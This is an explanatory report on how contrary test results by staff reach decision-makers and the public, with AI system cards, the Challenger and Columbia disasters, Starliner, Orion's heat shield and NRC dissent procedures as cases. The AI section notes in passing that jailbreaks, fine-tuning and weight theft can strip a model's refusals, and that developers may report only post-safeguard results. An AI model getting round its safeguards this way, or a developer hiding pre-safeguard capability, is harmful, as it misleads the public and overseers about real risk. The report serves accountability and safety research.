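# Internal dissent and the disclosure of contrary test results before public safety claims

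## How a contrary test result travels from a test team to the public

Organisations that build or license dangerous technology employ people to test it, and some of these testers get results that contradict what their organisation is about to say in public. For example, a reviewer at a drug regulator might doubt a drug that the agency plans to approve, or a tester at an AI company might find, a week before release, that the new model gives usable help with a weapon. Such disagreements are ordinary in technical work and often end harmlessly when someone explains the odd result, fixes the fault or postpones the launch. They become a problem when the organisation goes ahead and announces that the technology is safe, and the public has no way of knowing that the organisation's own staff had evidence to the contrary.

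A *dissenting finding* is a test result or technical judgement by staff that contradicts the conclusion their organisation is about to adopt or announce, whether or not the finding is correct. A *safety claim* tells the public, customers or a regulator that a system is safe, tested or under control. The *decision-maker* is the person or body with authority to launch, license, approve or release the system. Some organisations have a *dissent procedure*, a written internal process by which staff record a disagreement and receive a reasoned answer. *Whistleblowing* means reporting a danger or wrongdoing to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it, and the law may protect those who do so. The two can overlap, but staff can also use a dissent procedure when they disagree about evidence and nobody has done anything wrong.

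An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable of its time. When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually reports the evaluations in a *system card* (some companies say "model card" or "model report"). A *risk report* is a longer written argument, with supporting evidence, about how much risk the developer's models pose. An *external evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what the results oblige it to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which itself tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies named capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at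 which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections.

### Silence and half-truth

A *disclosure duty* is a legal or contractual obligation to report a fact to a regulator or the public, even if no one asks. People often confuse it with the duty not to mislead, which applies only once an organisation chooses to speak.

The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished silence from half-truths in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil with a sulfur content close to 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping body adopted a cap of 0.5%, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its share price fell 41%. An investor sued for fraud, arguing that securities regulations require companies to disclose known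 trends of this kind and that Macquarie's silence was therefore deceptive in itself. The Court unanimously held that the anti-fraud rule behind the suit covers false statements and half-truths, which are accurate statements that leave out a critical qualification, but not pure omissions. The regulator could still punish a breach of the disclosure duty, but the investor could sue under that rule only if the omission made something Macquarie had said misleading. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

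In *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, the law professor Langevoort (2025) worries that a company can keep a damaging fact to itself indefinitely if no disclosure rule covers it. A great deal therefore depends on how strictly courts police what the company does say. He thinks they police it weakly, because many judges examine single words and sentences, while investors are in effect listening to one side of a conversation. He borrows the phrase "artful paltering" for misleading people with true statements.

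The law described above protects investors. Patients, passengers and users of AI systems depend on other rules, including recent statutes that require AI developers to publish some of their safety information. The distinction between never mentioning a bad test and mentioning only the good one still applies, and a remedy for one may not address the other.

### Five places to lose a result

An organisation can avoid having a contrary result to report, without hiding anything, by setting no schedule for tests. METR found commitments on when and how often to evaluate in nine of the twelve safety frameworks. Only seven included an intention to use elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities with good prompts, useful tools and enough attempts.

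A test that is too easy can hide an improvement in a model's capability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on troubleshooting virology experiments, using a format with one correct answer per question. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so it looked no more capable. When the test's makers ran both models in the harder format they recommend, which requires picking out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The makers published their recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so nobody need have concealed anything, but someone reading the report in April 2025 still could not have learned of the difference from it.

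Next, someone writes up the result, and then someone summarizes it. A summary can soften a finding without stating anything false, for instance by giving only an average. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) use a made-up model with a mean score of 47.3% and a best run of 68.8%. They expect that a report will usually need both figures, because one dangerous answer can do harm even if the others are harmless. A poorly chosen comparison can also soften a finding. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the same chart, it showed that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, though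 the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Many organisations put a review body between the testers and the decision-maker. A reviewer may take a result for noise, think it is someone else's responsibility, or run out of time. McCaslin and colleagues note that AI companies often run and review evaluations under intense time pressure, and that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days with the results before a release. Under their standard, developers would state how long the team had. If a result is lost at this stage, it is hard to establish afterwards what happened, because the testers believe they sent it up and the decision-maker can truthfully deny having seen it.

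A decision-maker who receives a contrary result may have good grounds for overruling it, since deciding between conflicting pieces of evidence is the job, but the reasoning is lost if nobody writes it down. The best protection is to settle beforehand which results would change the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish those conditions and to state whether they registered them before testing, so that nobody can change them once the scores are in. Reed and colleagues looked for such conditions in three system cards from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found none specified concretely, although Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests. They accept that developers may have defensible reasons for judging the evidence as a whole. But if no one has fixed the conditions in advance, a decision-maker can discount a bad result without appearing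 to overrule anyone.

The public statement comes last, and more people shape it. In listed companies, Langevoort writes, a committee handles the hard questions, lawyers guide the drafting, and managers' instinct with bad news is to buy time and hope the problem goes away. He imagines a chief executive due to address investors just after the firm's largest customers have cut their purchases over poor quality. She talks about an exciting new product line and careful cash management, both real, but doesn't mention the customers. Over time, he writes, skill at rationalising such choices comes to dominate the discussion. A system card can likewise report only genuine tests and leave out the one with the contrary result. The last item on McCaslin and colleagues' checklist addresses this directly, as it covers whether the developer describes "any notable disagreements over results interpretation".

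### Before and after safeguards

AI models add a complication, because a developer can test a model before and after adding safeguards and get opposite results, both correct. For example, a developer might have a set of 100 questions about working with a dangerous virus. Professional virologists average 45 correct answers, and the developer's safety framework treats any score above 50 as dangerous. Without safeguards, the model answers 72 correctly. After the developer trains it to refuse such questions and adds a filter, it refuses 97 and gives useful answers to three. The company then announces, "In our tests, the model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons," without mentioning the first result.

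The company's statement is a fair account of the second run but misleading about the first, because most readers will think the model lacks the knowledge, when it has the knowledge but refuses to share it. If the company had said nothing, only a duty to disclose could have brought out the 72, but by making this statement it has told something very like a half-truth. The tester who ran the first test now has a dissenting finding, while the tester who ran the second has no complaint.

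The 72 matters because safeguards fail. Users find wordings that get round a refusal ("jailbreaks"). Customers allowed to train a model further on their own data can remove its refusals. Thieves may copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run it with no filter. For these reasons Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that developers should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards ("mitigations").

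Their argument rests on what a decision-maker could conclude from each combination of results. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses reliably is probably safe to release, even as open weights that anyone can download. If it lacks the abilities but refuses poorly, release may still be acceptable, with a warning that the safeguards need work before a more capable successor arrives. A model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals, like the invented one above, may be fit for release through a controlled service, but its developer must guard the weights and be very careful about letting customers retrain it. A model with dangerous abilities and weak refusals should not be released at all until its safeguards improve. A decision-maker who sees only one of the two results cannot tell which of these four cases applies.

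Bowen and colleagues tested four models, now old, for both chemistry knowledge and willingness to help with dangerous requests. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions, and willingness with 39 open-ended requests that a classifier had marked unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, with 70–75% correct, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 45% on knowledge. Neither test alone would have distinguished all three models. The numbers deserve little weight, because the researchers had no access to the versions without safeguards and used harmless-looking questions as a stand-in. They also call their cut-offs for "dangerous" arbitrary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their plain-language account.

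One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety, so if the model cannot do the dangerous thing, or reliably refuses to, the other test is unnecessary. Bowen and colleagues answer that evaluations should also guide planning for the next model and for when safeguards fail. That seems right, and the invented case gives another reason for both tests, since readers cannot check which of the two arguments a vague sentence rests on. A more practical objection is that a developer may have to build a version without refusals just for the test, and that version would be worth stealing. The score from before safeguards is also not always the alarming one. McCaslin and colleagues point out that removing safeguards by extra training can damage a model's performance, so even an honestly reported score may be too low.

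### Why not publish every dissent

Publishing test results lets outsiders catch mistakes and lets governments see the evidence behind a safety claim. As a further reason to publish, McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have supported safety claims with flawed or selective evidence before, citing Volkswagen's diesel emissions tests and Merck's data on the drug Vioxx. These reasons do not by themselves justify publishing every dissenting finding.

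Dissenters can be wrong. Tests can have bugs, small samples can mislead, and a specialist may see one risk clearly but miss the evidence that offsets it. A mistaken objection published without a reply could frighten people away from something useful. Publishing the reply with the objection would solve much of that problem.

Publishing some results would also help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides information from AI biosafety evaluations into three tiers to address this. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) puts research questions, broad methods, main findings and study limitations in the public tier. Detailed threat models and detailed interpretation of results go only to trusted networks of agencies, researchers and other developers. Specific vulnerabilities and private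 datasets stay with those responsible for fixing or guarding against the danger. The Forum's *Publications* page showed no revision of the tiers as of September 2026.

The scheme puts general risk levels, both before and after safeguards, in the public tier, so the developer in the invented example could not normally cite security as a reason for hiding that its model had crossed the danger line. But experts mostly disagree about interpretation, and detailed interpretation is in the restricted tier. The Forum also accepts that a developer whose model has crossed a threshold may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond the overall risk level, so the public may see less detail when a finding is more alarming. Reed and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which the developer shows the withheld details to an independent third party that publicly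 attests to what it saw.

The remaining reason not to publish testers' memos is candour. Testers who expect a memo to become public may word it with legal risk in mind, or raise the matter only in conversation. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and the argument also suits an organisation that would rather publish nothing.

Even taken together, these reasons bear only on what the public gets to see. They give no one an excuse for keeping a result from the decision-maker, or for leaving it unanswered inside the organisation. Three questions therefore apply to any case, and they can have different answers:

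1. Did the finding reach the decision-maker?
2. Did anyone answer it in writing?
3. Did the public claim reflect it?

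## NASA: from the Challenger teleconference to the Artemis II heat shield

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice, and the officials who gave the final approval never heard about the dispute. President Reagan set up a commission under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, to investigate. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) includes extensive testimony from the people who took part.

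### Why cold mattered

Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings, one behind the other. At ignition, gas pressure pushed the first ring into the gap it had to close, but also flexed the joint and widened the gap, so the ring had to seat within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had bench tests in which a ring kept contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds. He told the commission that from 170 to 330 milliseconds he no longer saw a high probability of a seal.

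Cold makes the ring slower to seal because it hardens the rubber and thickens the grease around it. Boisjoly compared pressing the cold rubber into the gap to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring sealed late, hot gas could escape past it ("blow-by") and burn some of it away, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to seal it.

NASA already knew the joint was troublesome. In December 1982 it classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", its term for a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985 engineers found a joint in which the first ring had failed and the second had begun to erode. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by placing a constraint on later launches, then waived it six times in a row.

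NASA relied on a chain of readiness reviews to carry such problems upward. Contractors certified their hardware at Level IV, and project managers like Mulloy reviewed it at Level III. Arnold Aldrich ran the whole shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, chaired the last review at Level I. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-rings, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of the problem in several inches of readiness papers for this launch. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The commission concluded that NASA had minimised the joint problems in management briefings even as those problems grew worse.

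### The evening of 27 January

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985. Thiokol's engineers raised their concern with Marshall in a first call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle project manager, understood them to be recommending a delay and thought that Aldrich should know. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

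A second, larger call began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol had faxed over about 14 charts, some of them handwritten, on past damage to the O-rings, small-scale tests and test firings of whole motors. Boisjoly stressed the January 1985 flight, in which soot had got past the first ring in both boosters and blackened the grease behind it, over an arc of 80 degrees in one and 110 degrees in the other. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, finished by recommending against a launch with O-rings colder than 53°F.

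The NASA managers pushed back. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. He reasoned that the second ring would seal if gas got past the first, but NASA had not counted on a back-up in its own classification since 1982. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that NASA might then have to wait until April. Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, at first stood by his engineers, then asked for five minutes to confer in private.

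Thiokol's caucus lasted about half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading them. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason remembered a rational discussion of the evidence, including tests in which an O-ring still sealed with a large piece cut out of it. Lund told the commission that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", whereas in every earlier review Thiokol had needed to prove that it was.

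Kilminster rejoined the call and read out Thiokol's case for launching, which granted that the cold was a concern but called the data inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, so the last document of the evening was a signed case for launch. Boisjoly did not help write it and did not see the final version until the next day.

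At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone and warned him that rough seas might delay the recovery of the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered them a Level III issue that had been resolved at that level. Early the next morning he and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold but that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas was not in the chain of officials who approved launches. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched that day if they had known all the facts. It learned of the teleconference from Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, according to the Online Ethics Center.

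### Weak charts and the burden of proof

The charts made a poor case that cold would break the seal. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight in October 1985, at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, which he knew from inspecting the hardware. But a comparison of two flights could not do much to persuade people who hadn't seen the hardware.

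A history of damaged joints also cannot show by itself whether cold causes the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cold flights and two warm flights came back with soot. Those four flights alone show no link to temperature. But if there were no other cold flights and 18 other warm flights came back clean, then every cold flight had soot, compared with only two of the 20 warm flights. The comparison depends on the clean flights, which people looking for causes of damage tend to leave out.

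The 53°F limit could also be challenged, because it was only the coldest temperature at which anyone had flown. Lund said his engineers did not know how much lower they could go.

McDonald had a better argument, which he put to the NASA managers at the launch site while his colleagues conferred in Utah. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor for use between 40 and 90°F, and he doubted that every part had passed even at 40°F. He could see why NASA disputed a 53°F minimum, but he could not see how it could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool after hours in extreme cold, whatever happened to the seals. Mulloy also had two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, but they used a test device instead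 of a real joint. The coldest test Mulloy knew of that included both the ring and its protective putty was at 40°F.

However weak the charts were, nobody had shown that the joint would work at 26°F. Whether that should have stopped the launch depends on who had to prove what. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, showed why it was absurd to ask Boisjoly to prove failure. If Boisjoly had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because "five of them didn't fail" that day.

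### Columbia: three requests for pictures

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. According to a NASA case study (2013) based on the accident board's report, the foam was about two feet long and hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. Engineers saw the strike on film but could not see the damage.

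Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed launch imagery, asked shuttle manager Wayne Hale for pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale had the security clearance for military imaging and knew how to request it, and he agreed to explore the possibility. This was the first of three requests during the flight, but NASA never obtained the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in the text reproduced by Spaceflight Now, counted at least eight further "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* describes one of them. Four days into the mission, the engineer Rodney Rocha e-mailed the Johnson Space Center to ask whether the crew had instructions to inspect the left wing, and he got no reply. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

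Unlike Thiokol's engineers, who had reached a conclusion on thin evidence, Rocha and Page were still asking for better pictures so that they could reach one. An organisation that ignores such a request never has a dissenting finding to overrule. The board did not accept that better pictures were indispensable. According to Spaceflight Now, it found that the information available during the mission was adequate to determine the foam's effect on the wing. Someone with the authority to insist on an answer might therefore have got one without satellite images.

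### How formal dissent works

The board recommended an independent technical authority for engineering, and NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* traces the present system to that recommendation. NASA now appoints technical authorities for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters, and they oversee programmes independently of the programmes' managers. The Challenger engineers could raise their concern to higher levels only through Reinartz and Mulloy, who had both managed the hardware they were judging, whereas engineers can now also raise a concern through a technical authority.

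NASA (2023), a set of staff slides, describes the procedure for dissent. Someone who objects to a decision first gives reasons and talks to the people involved. If that does not settle the matter, they can document the disagreement and raise it as a *Formal Dissent*. The disagreement must be substantive and important enough for a timely review by higher-level management, and the person must judge that the decision is not in NASA's best interests. The technical authorities guide the dissent through the process. Managers at the next level up review it and decide, and it can rise level by level as far as the NASA Administrator, who heads the agency. The slides promise no retribution or suppression.

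A dissenter at NASA gets a hearing and a decision but no veto, and management makes that decision, not the technical authority. In its governance handbook, NASA (2020) commits to communicating decisions "and their rationale", which is close to the reasoned answer that Thiokol's engineers never got. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have a comparable written procedure. NASA's definition of formal dissent covers review inside the agency but not informing the public.

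Contractors have a weaker claim to the dissent procedure, because NASA applies the handbook to them only so far as their contracts specify. An engineer in Boisjoly's position today could count on the procedure only if his employer's contract had the right clause, and he would still have to choose to use it. Boisjoly, who was on the line when Reinartz asked for objections, told the Rogers Commission that he had had his say, that he respected management's right to decide, and that he saw no point in doing more. A dissent procedure that depends on an individual going over his managers' heads at 11 p.m., hours before a launch, is hard to use.

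The rules are still changing. NASA called the procedure "Dissenting Opinion" until August 2020, and the handbook was set to expire in January 2025. NASA issued an interim version of its detailed space flight rules in December 2024, then extended it to January 2026 while a new edition awaited approval.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024 for a planned stay of eight to 14 days. Propulsion faults extended the capsule's flight to 93 days, and after ground tests NASA decided to bring it back empty. It landed in September 2024, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. In February 2025, NASA chartered an independent team to investigate the organisational and cultural causes as well as the technical ones.

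The investigation team finished in November 2025. On 19 February 2026, NASA released its 311-page report and classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, the category it had used for Challenger and Columbia. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the team's conclusion that hardware failures and gaps in qualification had combined with "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" to put the crew at unacceptable risk. Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) says the investigators also described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct during the mission. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote to staff that "the most troubling failure revealed by this investigation is not hardware". He blamed decision-making and leadership, according to *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*, and promised "leadership accountability" without saying what that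 would involve.

Boeing replied that it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and "significant cultural changes" in line with the findings, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

Michael Roberto and two colleagues studied the Columbia accident and found that NASA's culture made it hard for technical experts to voice dissent and share bad news. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) wrote that many of the same challenges seemed to have led to Starliner's problems. The comparison is fair within limits, since "communication breakdowns" can include much besides suppressed dissent. The two cases also ended differently, because managers made the cautious choice to send Starliner home without its crew, and it landed safely. The investigators still condemned the leadership,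 even though a written dissent procedure had been in force throughout, which suggests that they were judging how NASA had reached its decisions and not only how the flight turned out.

Isaacman has since rearranged the offices that handle technical disagreement. In May, Isaacman (2026) told staff in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* that the Associate Administrator, one of his most senior deputies, would also become Chief Engineer, and that the directorates that run missions would report directly to him. Citing the Columbia board, he argued that this keeps the Associate Administrator objective, since the person advising on missions no longer runs them. The drawback is that the mission chiefs' direct supervisor now decides any dissent that reaches the top. Isaacman wants the technical authorities to have "a bias toward achieving the Agency's goals". In the same letter, he ordered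 recommendations within 60 days on how to strengthen them while preserving their independence.

### Orion's heat shield

Orion is the capsule that carries astronauts to the Moon and back in NASA's Artemis programme. Its heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away to carry off heat. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022, the shield cracked and pieces of the charred layer broke off in 103 places, according to NASA's *Rigorous Analysis Confirms NASA's Artemis II Heat Shield Performance* (2026).

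NASA traced the loss to Artemis I's "skip" entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again, and then comes down for good. Engineers recreated the heating in a test facility and found that this path let gas build up inside the Avcoat until it fractured the shield, as Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* explains. By the time NASA identified the fault, it had already assembled the capsule for Artemis II, which was to carry four people. It kept the shield but shortened the distance between entry and splashdown, so that the shield would spend less time in the temperature range that had caused the trouble.

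Charles Camarda had researched heat shields at NASA and flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. Infobae's *La NASA revisa el desempeño del escudo térmico de la nave Orión* (2026) reports that he accused the agency of "playing Russian roulette" with the Artemis II crew and asked it not to launch people without a definitive fix to the design. He had left NASA by then, so he argued in public and not through the formal dissent procedure. His objection had substance, because NASA had found a flaw in the shield and its remedy was to avoid the conditions that exposed it.

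Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April. Photographs of a white patch on the heat shield soon led to claims online that the shield had failed. Isaacman replied that the patch was where engineers had expected it from ground tests. He said it was too early for conclusions, but he suspected that pictures would show a "stark difference" from Artemis I. WPTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online*, which quotes him, also states that NASA had changed how it applied the Avcoat before this flight. That appears to be a mistake, since NASA says its changes to the shield's design start with Artemis III.

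Later in April, NASA (2026) announced that the loss of char was "significantly reduced" and that inspectors had identified "no unusual conditions". It gave no count until October, when it reported nine spots of char loss, against the earlier 103, and a tenfold reduction in cracking and loss overall. The early statements proved accurate, although a reader who saw only "performed as expected" in April might not have guessed that the shield had lost any material. NASA made both the prediction and the measurements. Its engineers are still taking samples from the shield and comparing laser scans with their predictions of how much material would wear away.

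The safe landing is weak evidence about whether Camarda was right, just as 24 safe flights had been weak evidence about how O-rings would perform at 26°F. The count of damaged spots is better evidence. NASA's engineers had predicted before the flight that a shorter path would reduce the damage, and the large reduction that followed supports their account of the cause. One good flight cannot establish how much margin the crew had.

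NASA has changed the heat shield's design, as Camarda had asked, but later than he wanted. For Artemis III, it altered the Avcoat blocks so that gas can pass through them evenly. That mission, due in 2027, will stay in low Earth orbit, and a capsule returning from there enters the atmosphere much more slowly than one returning from the Moon. If NASA keeps to its schedule and new design, the altered blocks will first go through a return from the Moon on Artemis IV in 2028, with astronauts aboard.

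## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: written dissent and the Diablo Canyon earthquake dispute

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear reactors. It has two dissent procedures, while NASA has one. In *non-concurrence*, an employee refuses to approve a draft document. In a *differing professional opinion*, an employee challenges a position the agency has already adopted. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both to argue that the plant no longer met its licence, because nearby faults could shake it harder than the licence assumed. The agency rejected his argument, but its most senior staff official answered him in writing, which did not happen for Thiokol's engineers in 1986. The public could not read his opinion until after the press had reported on it.

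### Objecting to a draft

Before an NRC manager signs a document, a list of colleagues must approve, or "concur on", the draft. Under Management Directive 10.158 (NRC, 2020), anyone who wrote the draft, contributed to it or has to review it may refuse to concur. They must normally try to settle the matter by talking first. If that fails, they tell their supervisor and fill in a form, usually within five business days, giving their reasons, the likely effect on the agency's mission and the changes they would prefer. They can tick a box on the form to ask for a written answer.

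The Differing Views Program Manager checks that the objector is eligible and may bring the two sides together to seek a quick settlement. If they don't reach one, the objector's supervisor reviews the form and a senior executive takes charge of the case. The executive is normally the manager above the person due to sign the document, so the signer is not the only judge of the objection. The executive appoints a coordinator, who agrees a summary of the issues with the objector and then, if the objector asked for an answer, writes an evaluation detailed enough for an outsider to follow. The form goes back to everyone on the list, and colleagues who had already approved the draft can change their minds. Except in rare cases, the manager may sign the document only after these steps.

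If the document goes to the commissioners who head the agency, or to the Executive Director for Operations, who runs its staff, the form must go with it. A formal objection can stall partway up the chain, as the O-ring warning did, only if someone breaks this rule.

The procedure has no time limit of its own because its schedule depends on the document's due date. Managers should postpone that date when necessary and may not hold the objector accountable for the delay, but an objector close to a deadline will still know that the objection is holding up other people's work.

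Staff who disagree with a document can also ask to be taken off its list of approvers, and the agency then deletes their entry. Their supervisor has to tell the signer about the disagreement, but nobody has to answer it in writing.

The public normally sees a non-concurrence form only if the objector asks for its release and management agrees. Someone can also request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

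### Challenging a settled position

Once the agency has adopted a position in a signed document, staff who still disagree can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC (2023) sets out the current rules in Management Directive 10.159. Objectors describe the agency's position, explain how theirs differs and assess what could happen if the agency does not accept their view. They can also suggest people for the review panel.

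| Stage | Who acts | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Differing Views Program Manager, with the head of enforcement | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | The same manager, the objector and the deciding official | 10 |
| Choosing the panel | All of the above | 10 |
| Panel report | The panel | 75 |
| Decision | Office director or regional administrator | 30 |
| Filing an appeal | The objector | 15 |
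| Decision on the appeal | Executive Director or the commissioners | 77 |

The panel normally has three members, including someone from the objector's list if the objector has provided one. Its chair usually comes from outside the office handling the case and can never be the objector's boss or boss's boss. As far as possible, panel members should not have helped form the position under challenge.

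The panel only advises. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and is therefore judging their own staff's work. As a check on this, the objector should get a copy of the panel's report, so a director who rejects the panel's advice has to do so with the objector's knowledge and give reasons. An employee who loses can also appeal to the Executive Director, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The decision on appeal is final. Contractors may file an opinion but cannot appeal.

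The agency aims to reach a first decision within 135 business days, a little over six months, but the head of enforcement can extend that time. An objector who loses must still do any assigned work that follows from the decision. Staff keep a separate right to take safety concerns to the agency's Inspector General, the US Office of Special Counsel or Congress.

The agency keeps the papers from the public while a case is open. When the case closes, the agency asks the objector whether they want the file considered for publication. The deciding official then has the final say on which parts to release, consulting the agency's lawyers as necessary. An official who has just rejected an opinion can therefore also control how much of it the public reads. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, must by law publish its reviewers' disagreements about new drugs.

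### The faults near Diablo Canyon

The Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) runs two reactors at Diablo Canyon, on the Pacific coast near San Luis Obispo. The plant's licence requires essential equipment to keep working through a "safe shutdown earthquake", the strongest shaking that the geology around the site could produce. Engineers measure this shaking as peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. PG&E originally calculated about 0.2 g. It doubled that to 0.40 g for the design, and the NRC accepted the higher figure.

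Peck's *Differing Professional Opinion* (2013) explains why Diablo Canyon had a second earthquake figure besides 0.40 g. While the plant was under construction, oil company geoscientists discovered the Hosgri fault a few miles offshore. PG&E argued that it did not have to take this fault into account, and the NRC disagreed. They compromised on a separate "Hosgri evaluation", in which PG&E showed that the plant could shut down safely after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, with shaking of 0.75 g. In exchange, the NRC let PG&E use methods that were mostly less cautious than those used for the 0.40 g figure.

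In November 2008, PG&E told the NRC about a possible new fault, later named the Shoreline fault, about a mile from the plant. PG&E later put the fault 300 metres from the plant's inlet. The NRC published a preliminary analysis in April 2009, with a letter concluding that "the current licensing basis remains valid". In January 2011, PG&E sent the agency a fuller study of three local faults.

| Source of shaking | Peak ground acceleration | Multiple of the 0.40 g design value |
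|---|---|---|
| Los Osos fault | 0.60 g | 1.5 |
| Shoreline fault | 0.62 g | 1.55 |
| San Luis Bay fault | 0.70 g | 1.75 |
| Hosgri fault (separate evaluation) | 0.75 g | 1.9 |

The NRC's staff compared the three new figures with the 0.75 g used in the Hosgri evaluation. All three were lower, and they fell within the limits of a seismic study that PG&E had finished in 1988. The staff concluded that earlier analyses had already shown the plant could withstand stronger shaking, which gave "reasonable assurance of safety", and that PG&E should add the Shoreline fault to its safety documents as a case under the Hosgri evaluation.

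### Peck's argument

Peck objected that the plant had passed the 0.75 g test under easier rules. Engineers assess whether a pipe or valve will survive by calculating how the shaking travels from the ground through the building to that part. The result depends on assumptions such as damping, the share of the energy that the structure absorbs. Assuming lower damping generally gives a higher calculated stress. The Hosgri evaluation used different damping values, combined the earthquake with other loads differently and relaxed some stress limits. Charts in Peck's opinion show higher calculated stress in the 0.40 g case than in the 0.75 g case for some parts of the plant, including the mechanism that drives the control rods.

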